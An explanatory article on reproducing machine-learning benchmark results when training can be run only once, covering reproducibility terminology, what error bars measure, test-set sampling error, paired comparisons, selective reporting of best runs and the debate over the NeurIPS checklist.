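# Reproducing machine-learning benchmark results when training is too costly to repeat

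## What a benchmark score measures and what it means to reproduce it

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing machine-learning models. Usually, the model answers a list of questions, software marks each answer right or wrong, and the researchers publish the percentage of right answers. Researchers who propose a new method usually support it with a higher score than older methods reached. Reproducing such a result means, roughly, getting it again. Anyone can try this with a small model, but often not with a large one, because training (the long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit a great many examples) can cost so much that the team does it only once. Readers then have one score from one model and must decide how far to trust it.

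### The terms, on an example

Suppose a team has two ways of building a question-answering model, A and B. It trains one model each way and tests both on the same 10,000 questions. Model A gets 8,700 right and model B gets 8,760. The team reports 87.0% and 87.6% and concludes that B is better.

A and B are *recipes*. A recipe is everything that defines a training procedure except the random seed: the data, the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the settings. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) uses the term in nearly this sense but also includes the software environment. Under its definition, changing only the data makes a new recipe. A *training run* executes a recipe once and produces one trained model. Teams usually save copies of the weights during a run, and each copy is a *checkpoint*.

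Running the same training recipe twice does not normally give the same model, because the weights start from random values and the examples arrive in random order. An arbitrary number called the *random seed* fixes these choices. Choi and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 model cards (documentation pages) for fine-tuned language models, which are existing models adapted by further training. Of these cards, 110 listed a seed, and in 92 of those the seed was 42, a software default. Results can still vary when the seed is fixed. According to a footnote in *Error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, processors working in parallel can round numbers differently from one run to the next, and the effect can be as large as that of new starting weights.

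The 87.0% and the 87.6% are *single-run results*, because the team trained each recipe only once. Only three of the 300 cards in the survey gave results from more than one training run. Two publishers disclosed that the model they released was the best of three seeds, so the score on the card overstates what the recipe typically achieves.

The 10,000 questions are the *test set*, which the team used to score the models and kept out of training because models tend to do better on examples they have trained on. The difference between a model's scores on training and test examples is the *generalisation gap*. *Contamination* occurs when test questions or near-copies of them get into the training data anyway. The team wants to know each model's *true accuracy*, the accuracy it would have on unlimited questions from the source that supplied the test set. Nobody can measure this, so the 87.0% is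 an estimate, and the error from using a finite test set is *test-set sampling error*.

However, not everyone who quotes a score wants to estimate true accuracy. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions and is the same as true accuracy. Two models may differ significantly on one and not on the other. B's 60 extra right answers are a lead if the team cares only about these 10,000 questions. If the questions are meant to represent a wider population, the 60 count as a lead only if they exceed the difference that chance in selecting the questions could plausibly produce.

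### Three questions about one result

Somebody who asks whether the team's result is reproducible may have quite different things in mind.

To check whether model A would get the same score again, one can retest its saved weights. On the same 10,000 questions, the score should be 87.0% or close to it, though changes in the *harness* (the software that puts questions to a model and scores its answers) can shift it. On 10,000 new questions from the same source, the score would differ somewhat because of sampling error. Neither check involves training, so both take little compute for anyone who has the weights.

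Finding out whether the same recipe would score the same if trained again requires another training run with a new seed. That run produces a new model with its own true accuracy, and *run-to-run variance* is the variance in true accuracy among the models that one recipe produces. Retesting the old model, however often, gives no direct information about this variance, because that model is only one of the many the recipe could have produced.

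The conclusion that B is better can hold even when retraining reproduces neither published score. If retraining gives 86.1% for A and 86.9% for B, both scores have dropped but B still leads. If it instead gives 87.4% for A and 87.3% for B, each score is within half a point of the published one, which most people would call a success, but B no longer leads. The conclusion depends on the difference between the scores, which one can know more precisely than either score. In an example from the Edinburgh notes, a model that does slightly better than its rival on every one of 1,000 test cases is almost surely the better model, even if the uncertainty about each model's average is much larger than the gap between the averages. For this reason, analysts prefer a *paired comparison*, which compares two models question by question on the same test set.

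"B is better" is also ambiguous because it may refer to the two trained models or to the two recipes. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a paper about the language model BERT, distinguishes a model "artifact" from the training procedure that produced it, and warns that observations about the artifact are hard to extend to the procedure. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) grant that in practice people may care most about the trained model, since they will use it. They argue that science is interested in the process that produced the model, and that a single trained model is only a probe of that process. Both positions seem right for different readers. Evidence about model B is enough for a company that will deploy it, but a laboratory that plans to use recipe B for its next project needs evidence about the recipe.

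Bouthillier and colleagues also use three terms, taken from earlier work by the physician Steven Goodman and co-authors, that roughly match the three questions. *Methods reproducibility* means that rerunning the original code leads to the same results. *Results reproducibility* means that a reimplementation gives statistically similar values; *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as stability under expected sources of variation such as the seed. *Inferential reproducibility* means that a different experimental setup supports the same conclusion. If a technique outperforms the alternatives on several image datasets but not on another similar one, the broad conclusion is not reproducible in this sense, and researchers have to narrow it, perhaps to small datasets or certain kinds of image.

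Methods reproducibility doesn't fit the three questions exactly, because it includes retraining as long as the seed stays the same. If the team published its code and seed, someone else could rerun everything and get exactly 87.0% without learning how recipe A does with any other seed. Bouthillier and colleagues object that fixing the seed can limit a conclusion to that seed without anyone noticing. Exact reruns are still useful. In *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, a short history of the terms, Plesser (2018) argues for keeping code and data because they let others find out why a rerun failed.

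### Reproducible, replicable, repeatable

"Reproduce" and related words have conflicting meanings, which Plesser traces to two traditions. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout used "reproducing" for running the same software on the same data, and in the usage that grew from his work, "replicating" means writing new software from the published description. Experimental scientists had long used "reproducibility" for something more demanding. In a chemistry textbook that Plesser quotes, one student's titrations in quick succession show repeatability, while titrations by different staff in different laboratories show reproducibility.

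The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 to match other fields (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 and a "Results Reproduced" badge awarded since the change both mean that a different team got the result with the original authors' materials.

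Agreeing on what one pair of words means would not settle the matter either. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, sorts studies into four categories by whether the data and the analysis change. A result is reproducible if both stay the same, replicable if only the data change, robust if only the analysis changes (for instance, when the code is reimplemented), and generalisable if both change. So a group that rewrites the code for recipe A and trains on the original data has tested robustness under this scheme, but replicability under the next scheme.

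That scheme comes from *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 101 papers published since 2017. The review includes only papers that present themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, terms it found were used interchangeably. It sorts the papers into eight aspects by main focus.

| Aspect | Main concern | Share of papers |
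|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Can the original authors get the result again with their own code and data? | 12.9% |
| Reproducibility | Can a different team get it with the authors' code and data? | 16.8% |
| Replicability | Can a different team get the same or a congruent result with different code, data or both? | 15.8% |
| Adaptability | Does the original code give similar results on new data? | 4.0% |
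| Model selection | How can one reliably decide which of several models to use? | 19.8% |
| Label and data quality | Is the labelling process consistent, with few errors? | 4.0% |
| Meta and incentive | What encourages or discourages rigour? | 13.9% |
| Maintainability | Does the result hold up as people, code and data change over time? | 12.9% |

The first three rows add up to 45.5%, so more than half of the papers that describe themselves with one of the three words are mainly about something else. The largest group, model selection, deals with the problem in the team's conclusion, which is how to tell whether A or B is better. The groups overlap, since many of the papers cover several aspects, and Raff and colleagues are not wholly consistent themselves (their summary assigns adaptability to the original authors, while their discussion assigns it to a different team). The order they propose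 is still useful. Repeatability comes before reproducibility, and reproducibility before replicability, because if a team cannot get its own number again, others have no reason to expect that they will. Success at an early step does not guarantee success at the next. Their example is a random search for good training settings, which is easy to repeat with the original code and seeds but can still hinder replication because its outcome varies so much.

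A rule used in physical measurement avoids most of the disagreement over what "reproducible" means. In the terminology that NIST (1994) recommends, a valid statement of reproducibility has to specify which conditions changed. By this rule, anyone who calls a benchmark result reproducible has to add, for example, "under a new seed", "on new questions" or "with rewritten code".

### What an error bar measures

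The same rule applies to the ± that sometimes follows a score. Suppose the team could, after all, afford five runs of recipe A, and that they scored 86.7, 86.7, 87.0, 87.3 and 87.3 on the 10,000 questions. The mean is the sum divided by the number of runs, here 87.0. The *standard deviation* describes how far individual values typically lie from the mean:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

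Four of the five scores are 0.3 percentage points from the mean and one equals it. The squared distances add up to 0.36, and dividing by four gives 0.09. The sample standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.3 percentage points.

A *standard error* is also a standard deviation, but of an estimate. It describes how much the estimate would vary if one repeated the whole study many times. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives a medical example in which the blood sugar of 36 people has a mean of 106 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, which describes how much people differ. If 10,000 such studies each sampled 36 people from the same population, the standard deviation of the 10,000 means would be about 5 mg/dL. This is the standard error, and it describes how precisely one study measures the population's average. Studying more people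 would reduce the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same.

A *95% interval* extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 96 to 116. The 95% means that if one repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. An interval of one standard error either side would contain it only about 68% of the time. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, objects that AI developers commonly plot this shorter interval and that people read it as near certainty.

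The entry "87.0 ± 0.3" in a results table can have several meanings. The 0.3 could be the standard deviation over the five runs above, which used different seeds and the same questions. In that case, the next run will typically land about 0.3 points from the average. It could also be the standard error of one model's score, which is also about 0.3 points for 87.0% on 10,000 questions. This estimates how much the same model's score would vary across different samples of questions, but not how much it would change with retraining. Or the 0.3 could be half the width of a 95% interval for the mean of several runs, which describes uncertainty about the recipe's average score rather than the spread of individual runs.

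Authors often don't say what their error bars show, according to the Edinburgh notes. Arawjo found that the data company Scale AI printed a ± that its full leaderboard described only as a "range", and that the AI developer Anthropic described some error bars as coming from bootstrap sampling (redrawing at random from the existing data) without saying whether they were standard errors or intervals. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, reproduced in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), authors should state which factors of variability their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

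The team in the example has only one run of each recipe, so it cannot report the spread between runs. The formula for the standard deviation divides by n − 1, which is zero for a single run. The team can still compute a correct error bar from the 10,000 questions and print it next to the 87.0%, but that bar would describe only model A.

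## Why expensive studies report one run without error bars

Few developers report more than one training run. In the survey of model cards described above, three in 300 did. Authors who explain the omission often cite cost.

### What a second run costs

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) considered training each of their language models with several random seeds, but decided against it because 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars in computing. Pythia is a set of 16 models built for research, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size once on the Pile, a large public text collection, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate passages.

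The paper also lists computing time in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). Training one model of each size took 136,070 GPU-hours, including 72,300 for the largest model and 510 for the smallest. At $10 million for 25 seeds, each seed would cost $400,000. That is about $2.90 per GPU-hour if a seed means one model of each size, or about $1.50 if it covers both copies of the suite. At those prices, one more run of the largest model would have cost roughly $100,000 to $200,000, and 25 runs of the smallest would have cost $20,000 to $40,000 in total. Cost is therefore a strong reason not to repeat the large models, but a much weaker one for the small models.

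Pythia was far from the largest suite even in 2023. Biderman and colleagues compare it with OPT, whose largest model has 175 billion parameters. If computing time grows in proportion to model size, training that model once on as much text as Pythia would take about a million GPU-hours and cost 1.5 to 3 million dollars at the same prices. This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows why nobody repeats such a run just to see how much the score varies.

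The Pythia team used 544,280 GPU-hours in total, four times the figure for training one model of each size. Half of that went on a first version of the suite, which the team replaced after deciding to give all sizes the same batch size (the amount of text processed per training step) and to fix an inconsistency in the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Comparing the two versions doesn't measure run-to-run variance, because the recipe changed between them. The team's other reason for skipping repeats was that it thought one copy of each model was the best use of its resources. A repeat mainly measures how much scores vary, and even a team that could easily afford one could spend the same money on a new model or experiment.

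### The checklist and its acceptable "no"

Since 2021, NeurIPS has required authors to complete a checklist when they submit a paper. In 2021 and 2022, the only question on error bars was whether authors had reported them, "e.g., with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times" (NeurIPS, 2022). Most readers would take this to be about repeated training. In 2023 the organisers widened the question to include other information about statistical significance, and in 2024 they added detailed guidelines.

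The version for NeurIPS (2026) keeps those guidelines. Authors should also state their assumptions, for instance that errors follow a normal distribution. They may draw bars of one standard error if they say so. If they have not checked that the errors are normal, they should describe a longer bar as two standard errors rather than a 96% interval. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate. The question no longer mentions the seed, and the guidelines list initialisation as one of several possible sources of variability. A team with a single trained model could now apparently answer "yes" by reporting an interval computed from the test questions, as long as it said what the interval covers.

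In both 2022 and 2026, the conference's checklist instructions call "no" a "perfectly acceptable" answer if the authors justify it, and the first sample justification is that error bars would be "too computationally expensive". A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. The organisers reject papers submitted without the checklist, so authors must state whether they report error bars, but they don't have to repeat runs to produce them. The instructions also ask authors to consider how broadly their claims apply if they did only a few runs, and promise that reviewers will not penalise honesty about limitations.

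Ahmed and Oyallon (2026), for example, used the exemption in *Know What You Need*, which proposes saving memory during training by recomputing only part of a network's intermediate results. They answered "no" because their results rest on single training runs "due to computational cost", which they also discuss as a limitation. The differences in their main result are small. In a language model with 488 million parameters, the method raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 1.2% to 2.5%, depending on which layers it covered. Without repeats, readers cannot tell how much of such a small difference comes from the seed. But a paper like this compares several variants of a method, and each would need its own repeats, so the total computation grows quickly even when the models are small.

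Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Representations Augmented Autoregressive Biological Sequence Generation*, built a model that infers the amino-acid sequence of a protein fragment from mass-spectrometry data. They wrote that they ran each main experiment once "due to cost consideration".

In the third case, *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give a different reason, the cost of testing their image generators. They wrote that evaluation takes hours on a GPU and that running several benchmarks with several seeds was not feasible. At the prices implied by the Pythia estimate, a ten-hour evaluation costs 15 to 30 dollars. Several benchmarks would multiply that, but the total would probably still be affordable for a company laboratory such as Qualcomm AI Research, where they worked. Money may not have been the real constraint,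 since researchers close to a deadline can run out of time and free processors first.

### How often papers report uncertainty

Trosten, in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, checked ten papers from the 2016 to 2020 editions of CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. They were the five most cited papers and another five drawn at random from the 200 most cited. None of the ten reported any measure of uncertainty or ran a hypothesis test (a calculation of how easily chance alone could produce the observed difference). Seven had public code.

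None of the ten papers reported uncertainty, but the sample is small and Trosten was the only judge. The five randomly chosen papers are the fairest guide to the other highly cited ones. If 45% of those papers reported uncertainty, five chosen at random would still include none about one time in 20, so the survey cannot rule out a share that high. All ten papers also predate the NeurIPS checklist and come from a different conference, so they cannot show whether the checklist changed anything.

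Publishing code had become common among these papers but error bars had not, even though several of the teams must have had what they needed to compute simple ones. This contrast may be the more useful finding. Trosten says leading conferences encourage open code but do not encourage measures of uncertainty in the same way. That is only partly fair to NeurIPS, whose 2022 checklist asked about both.

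### Error bars that need no second run

A team can compute an error bar for test-set sampling error without any further training, using the per-question results it already has. For plain accuracy, the calculation needs only the score and the number of questions, and takes seconds. For more complicated scores, the team can bootstrap the per-question results.

The Pythia paper gives a ± beside every score in its results tables, although Biderman and colleagues could not afford 25 seeds. The 12-billion-parameter model, for example, gets 0.705 ± 0.006 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The ± cannot be a spread between seeds, because the team trained only one copy of each model. It seems to come from a formula based only on the score and the number of questions. Such a formula would explain why, on WSC, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the five of the eight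 models that score 0.365 all have the same ± of 0.047.

So cost explains why Zhang and colleagues trained each model once, but not why they gave no interval over their test spectra. The case of Nguyen and colleagues is less clear-cut. They score their generator with FID, which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. FID is not an average of right and wrong answers, so the simple formula does not apply. The most direct check is to generate new images, which takes some compute, though much less than training.

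The sample justification in the checklist may add to the confusion because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of error bars. An author who has read that error bars can be too expensive, and who knows that retraining is, may not consider error bars that don't require retraining.

Convention is another likely explanation. Readers expect a table of bare percentages, and a new paper without error bars looks normal if earlier papers had none. Trosten rejects the defence that this is fair because everyone compares methods on the same terms, since laboratories differ in how much they tune and select. The convention may be weakening. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that AI companies have recently published more error bars, including standard errors that Google DeepMind gave for the accuracy of a mathematics system.

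Researchers may also be unsure which sample size to use. Suppose a team asks model A each of 10,000 questions five times because its answers vary, and the questions come in groups of ten about the same passage. The team then has 50,000 answers, 10,000 questions, 1,000 passages and one training run. Treating the answers as independent makes the error bar much too short, since answers to the same question tend to agree. The number of passages matters most for a claim about how model A would do on new passages, but a claim about the recipe used to train it has a sample size of one. Researchers who cannot decide between these may find it easier to report no error bar than to defend one.

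Finally, authors have little to gain from reporting error bars. Trosten calls beating all competitors on standard benchmarks "a golden ticket to publication", and an error bar can only make such a win look less certain. Trosten also says reviewers tend to reject simple methods for "lack of novelty" and favour complicated ones, which take longer to train and are harder to evaluate properly. These are an insider's suggestions about motives, which the survey did not test.

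### Publishing the best of several runs

The same incentive can lead a team to train a recipe several times and publish only the best result. Trosten lists this cherry-picking among the field's questionable practices but left it out of the survey because a reader can hardly detect it in the finished paper. The two publishers mentioned above are unusual in disclosing that their model was the best of three seeds.

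Suppose that A and B are the same recipe under two names, and that a team trains A once, trains B five times and publishes the best B. Each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest, and five are of B, so B wins with probability 5/6. With k runs of B the probability is k/(k + 1), however the scores are distributed. The size of the lead does depend on the distribution, and the table assumes that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, as in the five invented runs of recipe A.

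| Runs of B, with only the best published | Chance that B beats a single run of A | B's average lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.46 |
| 25 | 96% | 0.59 |

With 25 runs, two identical recipes differ on average by about 0.6 percentage points, the gap between 87.0% and 87.6% in the example. Real recipes may vary more or less between runs, as a later section describes.

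A company that will deploy one of several models has good reason to pick the best. But if it uses the same questions to pick the model and to report its score, the score will partly reflect luck on those questions. It can avoid this by picking on one set of questions and reporting on another, though the score will still overstate how well the training recipe usually performs.

High costs give some protection against selective reporting, since a team that can barely afford one run cannot pick the best of 25. The team can still choose among datasets, metrics and older methods for comparison, as Trosten mentions. It could also choose among checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 for each model, and reporting whichever scored highest on the test set would be selection too, although the gain would usually be smaller than with independent runs because checkpoints from one run resemble each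 other.

Papers can help readers by stating how many runs there were, as Zhang and colleagues did when they wrote that they ran each main experiment once. They can also keep discarded versions available. When Biderman and colleagues replaced the first version of Pythia, they explained what had changed, reran their analyses to confirm that the findings held, and left the old models online under another name. The NeurIPS checklist also encourages disclosure through a separate item on computing resources. In 2022 NeurIPS only encouraged authors to estimate the total for the whole project. The 2026 guidelines say that a paper should disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed or preliminary ones. This disclosure can alert readers to unpublished runs, but it does not include their scores.

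### The case against requiring error bars

Some researchers think the checklist should not ask for error bars at all. The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht argued this in July 2025. Jessica Hullman wondered why some researchers dismiss calls for better reporting of uncertainty, and quoted Recht's phrase "a weird obsession with statistics". Her post, *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, appeared on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Recht replied in *metascience of pull requests* (2025).

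Recht criticizes the part of statistics that uses significance tests and error bars to make claims about new data. In Recht's view, machine learning developed largely without it and would have built nothing by following its rules. Even testing on held-out data came from practice, and Recht holds that statistical theory still does not explain why it works so well. Recht therefore thinks that warnings about testing many hypotheses and publishing the favourable ones are "wildly overstated".

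Recht also endorses points that a commenter called Anoneuoid made under Hullman's post. One is that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors, since a benchmark may differ from the work a user wants done. Anoneuoid gave the example of a coding leaderboard whose rankings did not match their own experience, because their programming language, tools and prompts were different. An error bar on the leaderboard score would not reveal this, and could give "a facade of rigor". Another point is that a machine-learning paper now works like an advertisement for a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. Readers can try the code and keep it if it helps, so they don't need 90 pages of robustness checks.

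When Hullman asked critics of the checklist for an alternative, Recht proposed requiring authors to release code, data and models. NeurIPS requires only some way to reproduce a result, and Recht blames the influence of companies for the lack of a stricter rule.

In a reply on the blog, Hullman agreed that statistical methods can lend false rigour and did not defend significance testing, but objected that some papers print error bars without saying what they represent. Hullman argued that dismissing the checklist without offering an alternative suggests that uncertainty can stay "an afterthought". Another reply pointed out that papers usually present their method as superior in general, not just in a few settings, and that such a claim needs support. Anoneuoid answered that this overclaiming is itself a systematic error, which error bars would not fix.

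Gelman called the checklist "ridiculously detailed" and its concern with significance and error bars a bad idea, but disagreed with Recht's description of statistics as a set of arbitrary rules. Gelman values preregistration (publishing a study's plan before carrying it out) but would not make it compulsory. Recht agreed that there should be few requirements and would keep only the one on openness.

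Recht's argument is strongest when a method takes little compute to try. If recipe B is a small change to a program that trains in an hour, a hundred people can test it on their own problems, and their combined results will be more useful than an error bar in the original paper. The argument is weaker for the studies discussed here. People with the code and weights can retest model B, but few can afford to retrain it, so open testing doesn't show how recipe B would perform with another seed. The companies that train the largest models are also the least open, and Recht acknowledges that some of them are moving towards not publishing at all.

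The objection that error bars suggest false rigour applies to single-run results, because many readers will assume that an error bar computed from the test questions also covers variation between training seeds. A one-sentence note saying what the bar covers would prevent most of that misreading.

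## How test-set size limits the precision of a score

Model A's score of 87.0% may differ from its true accuracy because of test-set sampling error. When the model's weights are fixed, the likely size of that difference depends on the number of test questions.

### The standard error of one score

Let p be the model's true accuracy, and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A question drawn at random from the source scores 1 with probability p, so the average score is p. The variance is the average squared distance from p, which is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of right answers among n questions has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

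$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Nobody knows p, so in practice one puts in the measured accuracy. For 0.87, p(1 − p) is 0.1131.

| Questions | Standard error, in percentage points | 95% interval around a score of 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 80.4% to 93.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 84.9% to 89.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.34 | 86.3% to 87.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.034 | 86.93% to 87.07% |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions, and one more reliable decimal place takes 100 times as many. It also depends on the model's accuracy. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right and 0.1 points for one that gets 99% right.

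The formula also gives the number of test questions from a score and its standard error. If the ± 0.047 beside Pythia's score of 0.365 on WSC is a binomial standard error, the test had only about 105 questions, which explains why five models of very different sizes could get the same score.

For answers that can earn partial credit, the general formula for the standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide written at Anthropic, that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for right-or-wrong answers even for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

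### Two models on the same questions

Model B scored 87.6%, with a standard error of 0.33 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of 10,000 questions, their errors would be independent and the variances would add:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{0.336^2 + 0.330^2} \approx 0.47$$

B's lead of 0.6 points would then be 1.3 standard errors, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.3 to 1.5 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in five.

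But A and B answered the same questions. A test set with unusually many hard questions lowers both scores, and this shared luck largely cancels in the difference. Suppose that exactly one of the models is right on 600 questions, B on 330 of them and A on 270. Score each question +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 for the other 9,400. The mean is 60/10,000, or 0.006, which is B's lead. The mean of the squares is 600/10,000, or 0.06, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 0.059964. The paired standard error is therefore

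$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{0.059964}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0024$$

or 0.24 points, about half the unpaired figure. B's lead is now 2.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.1 points. Equally good models would differ by this much about one time in 70. The University of Edinburgh notes advise declaring a winner when the mean difference is "several standard errors" from zero, and a cautious reader might want more than 2.4.

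Miller expresses the gain from pairing through the correlation between the two models' question scores:

$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

When the correlation is zero, this is the unpaired formula. In the example, the correlation is 0.73. Miller calls the reduction in variance "free", since models usually agree to some extent on which questions are hard.

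How much pairing improves precision depends on how often the models disagree, which readers can't work out from the two headline scores. If the mistakes of A and B were unrelated, the models would disagree on about 2,200 questions instead of 600, and the paired standard error would be 0.47 again. B's lead would not be significant at the usual 5% level if the models disagreed on more than about 940 questions. To check the comparison, a reader therefore needs each model's answer to every question, or at least the number of questions that both models, only A, only B, and neither got right.

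McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such data, uses only the questions on which the models disagree. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) compares models this way and releases the scores of all 19 models on every item. With b and c as the two counts of disagreements, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{59^2}{600} \approx 5.8$$

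Chance alone gives a value at least this large about 1.6% of the time, in line with the paired standard error.

A test set can also be too small to detect a real difference reliably. To detect a true difference δ with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, Miller's formula requires

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s_{A-B})}{\delta^2}$$

independent questions, where the variance is that of the question-by-question differences. Miller's own example needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. For a true lead of 0.6 points and the variance above, the answer is about 13,000. With 10,000 questions the team had roughly a 69% chance of finding such a lead significant.

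Many score gaps on public leaderboards are too small for the benchmark to measure reliably. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied the same 80% standard to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to meet it. Yang and Chen's *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model ranks above the next. It found that 391 lacked statistical support, even before allowing for providers who test several private versions and publish the best.

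### Standard errors in tables, intervals in plots

Miller recommends printing the number of questions and putting the standard error in parentheses under each score, as other sciences do. Readers of a table can multiply the standard error by 1.96 to get the margin on each side of the score for a 95% interval. Readers of a plot usually judge by eye whether the error bars overlap, so it matters more there whether the bars show standard errors or 95% intervals.

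Suppose two independent scores have equal standard errors and error bars that just touch. If the bars show one standard error each way, the scores are two standard errors apart. The standard error of their difference is 1.41 times that of either score, so the gap is 1.41 standard errors of the difference, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If the bars show 95% intervals, the gap is 2.77 standard errors of the difference, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 0.6% of the time. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* recommends 95% intervals for plots and accepts this extra caution because benchmarks are imperfect measures anyway. It also proposes a bar that is solid over the 95% interval and fades out towards the 99.9% interval, so that readers don't treat the end of the bar as a sharp cutoff.

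Neither kind of bar works well for models tested on the same questions. The 95% intervals for A and B overlap between 87.0% and 87.7%, yet the paired comparison finds a significant lead. In *Machine Learning State-of-the-Art with Uncertainties* (2022), Steinbach, Gernhardt and colleagues added 95% intervals to a figure from a prominent paper on image classifiers. The interval of every modified network overlapped that of the unmodified one. They thought this weakened the paper's claim of an improvement, and it does, but overlap can't refute the claim because the networks classified the same images. Steinbach and colleagues say a firm conclusion would need a test such as McNemar's. When the claim is about a difference, the clearest plot shows the difference with its own interval, which for A and B is 0.6 points with a bar from 0.1 to 1.1.

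### Questions that come in groups

All these calculations treat the questions as independent draws, but in many benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and MGSM, a mathematics test, contains each problem in several languages. A model that gets one question about a passage wrong is more likely to get the others wrong too, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages.

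Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, which comes from the social sciences. If s with subscripts i and c is the score on question i in group c, and s̄ is the overall average, Miller's formula simplifies to

$$SE_{clustered} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

For each group, one adds up the distances of the scores from the average, counting scores below it as negative, and squares the total. If the model tends to get a group's questions all right or all wrong, the distances have the same sign, the totals are large and the standard error grows. If the answers within a group are unrelated, the distances partly cancel and the result is about the same as the ordinary standard error. If a group's answers always agree, the whole group counts as one observation. Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

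| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that the 9,622 DROP questions measure the score about as precisely as 1,030 independent questions would.

The same calculation can compare two models on grouped questions if it uses the differences between their scores. When all groups have m questions, a shortcut from survey statistics multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two questions in the same group. Suppose the team's test has ten questions about each passage, and the differences between A and B have a correlation of 0.1 within a passage. The variance then grows by a factor of 1.9, and the paired standard error rises from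 0.24 to 0.34 points. B's lead falls to 1.8 standard errors and is no longer significant. A correlation of 0.07 would be enough to make the lead non-significant.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which turns each of its templates for school mathematics problems into many variants, and scored a small mathematics model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so it contained the model's score on the full pool 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% of the time with ten.

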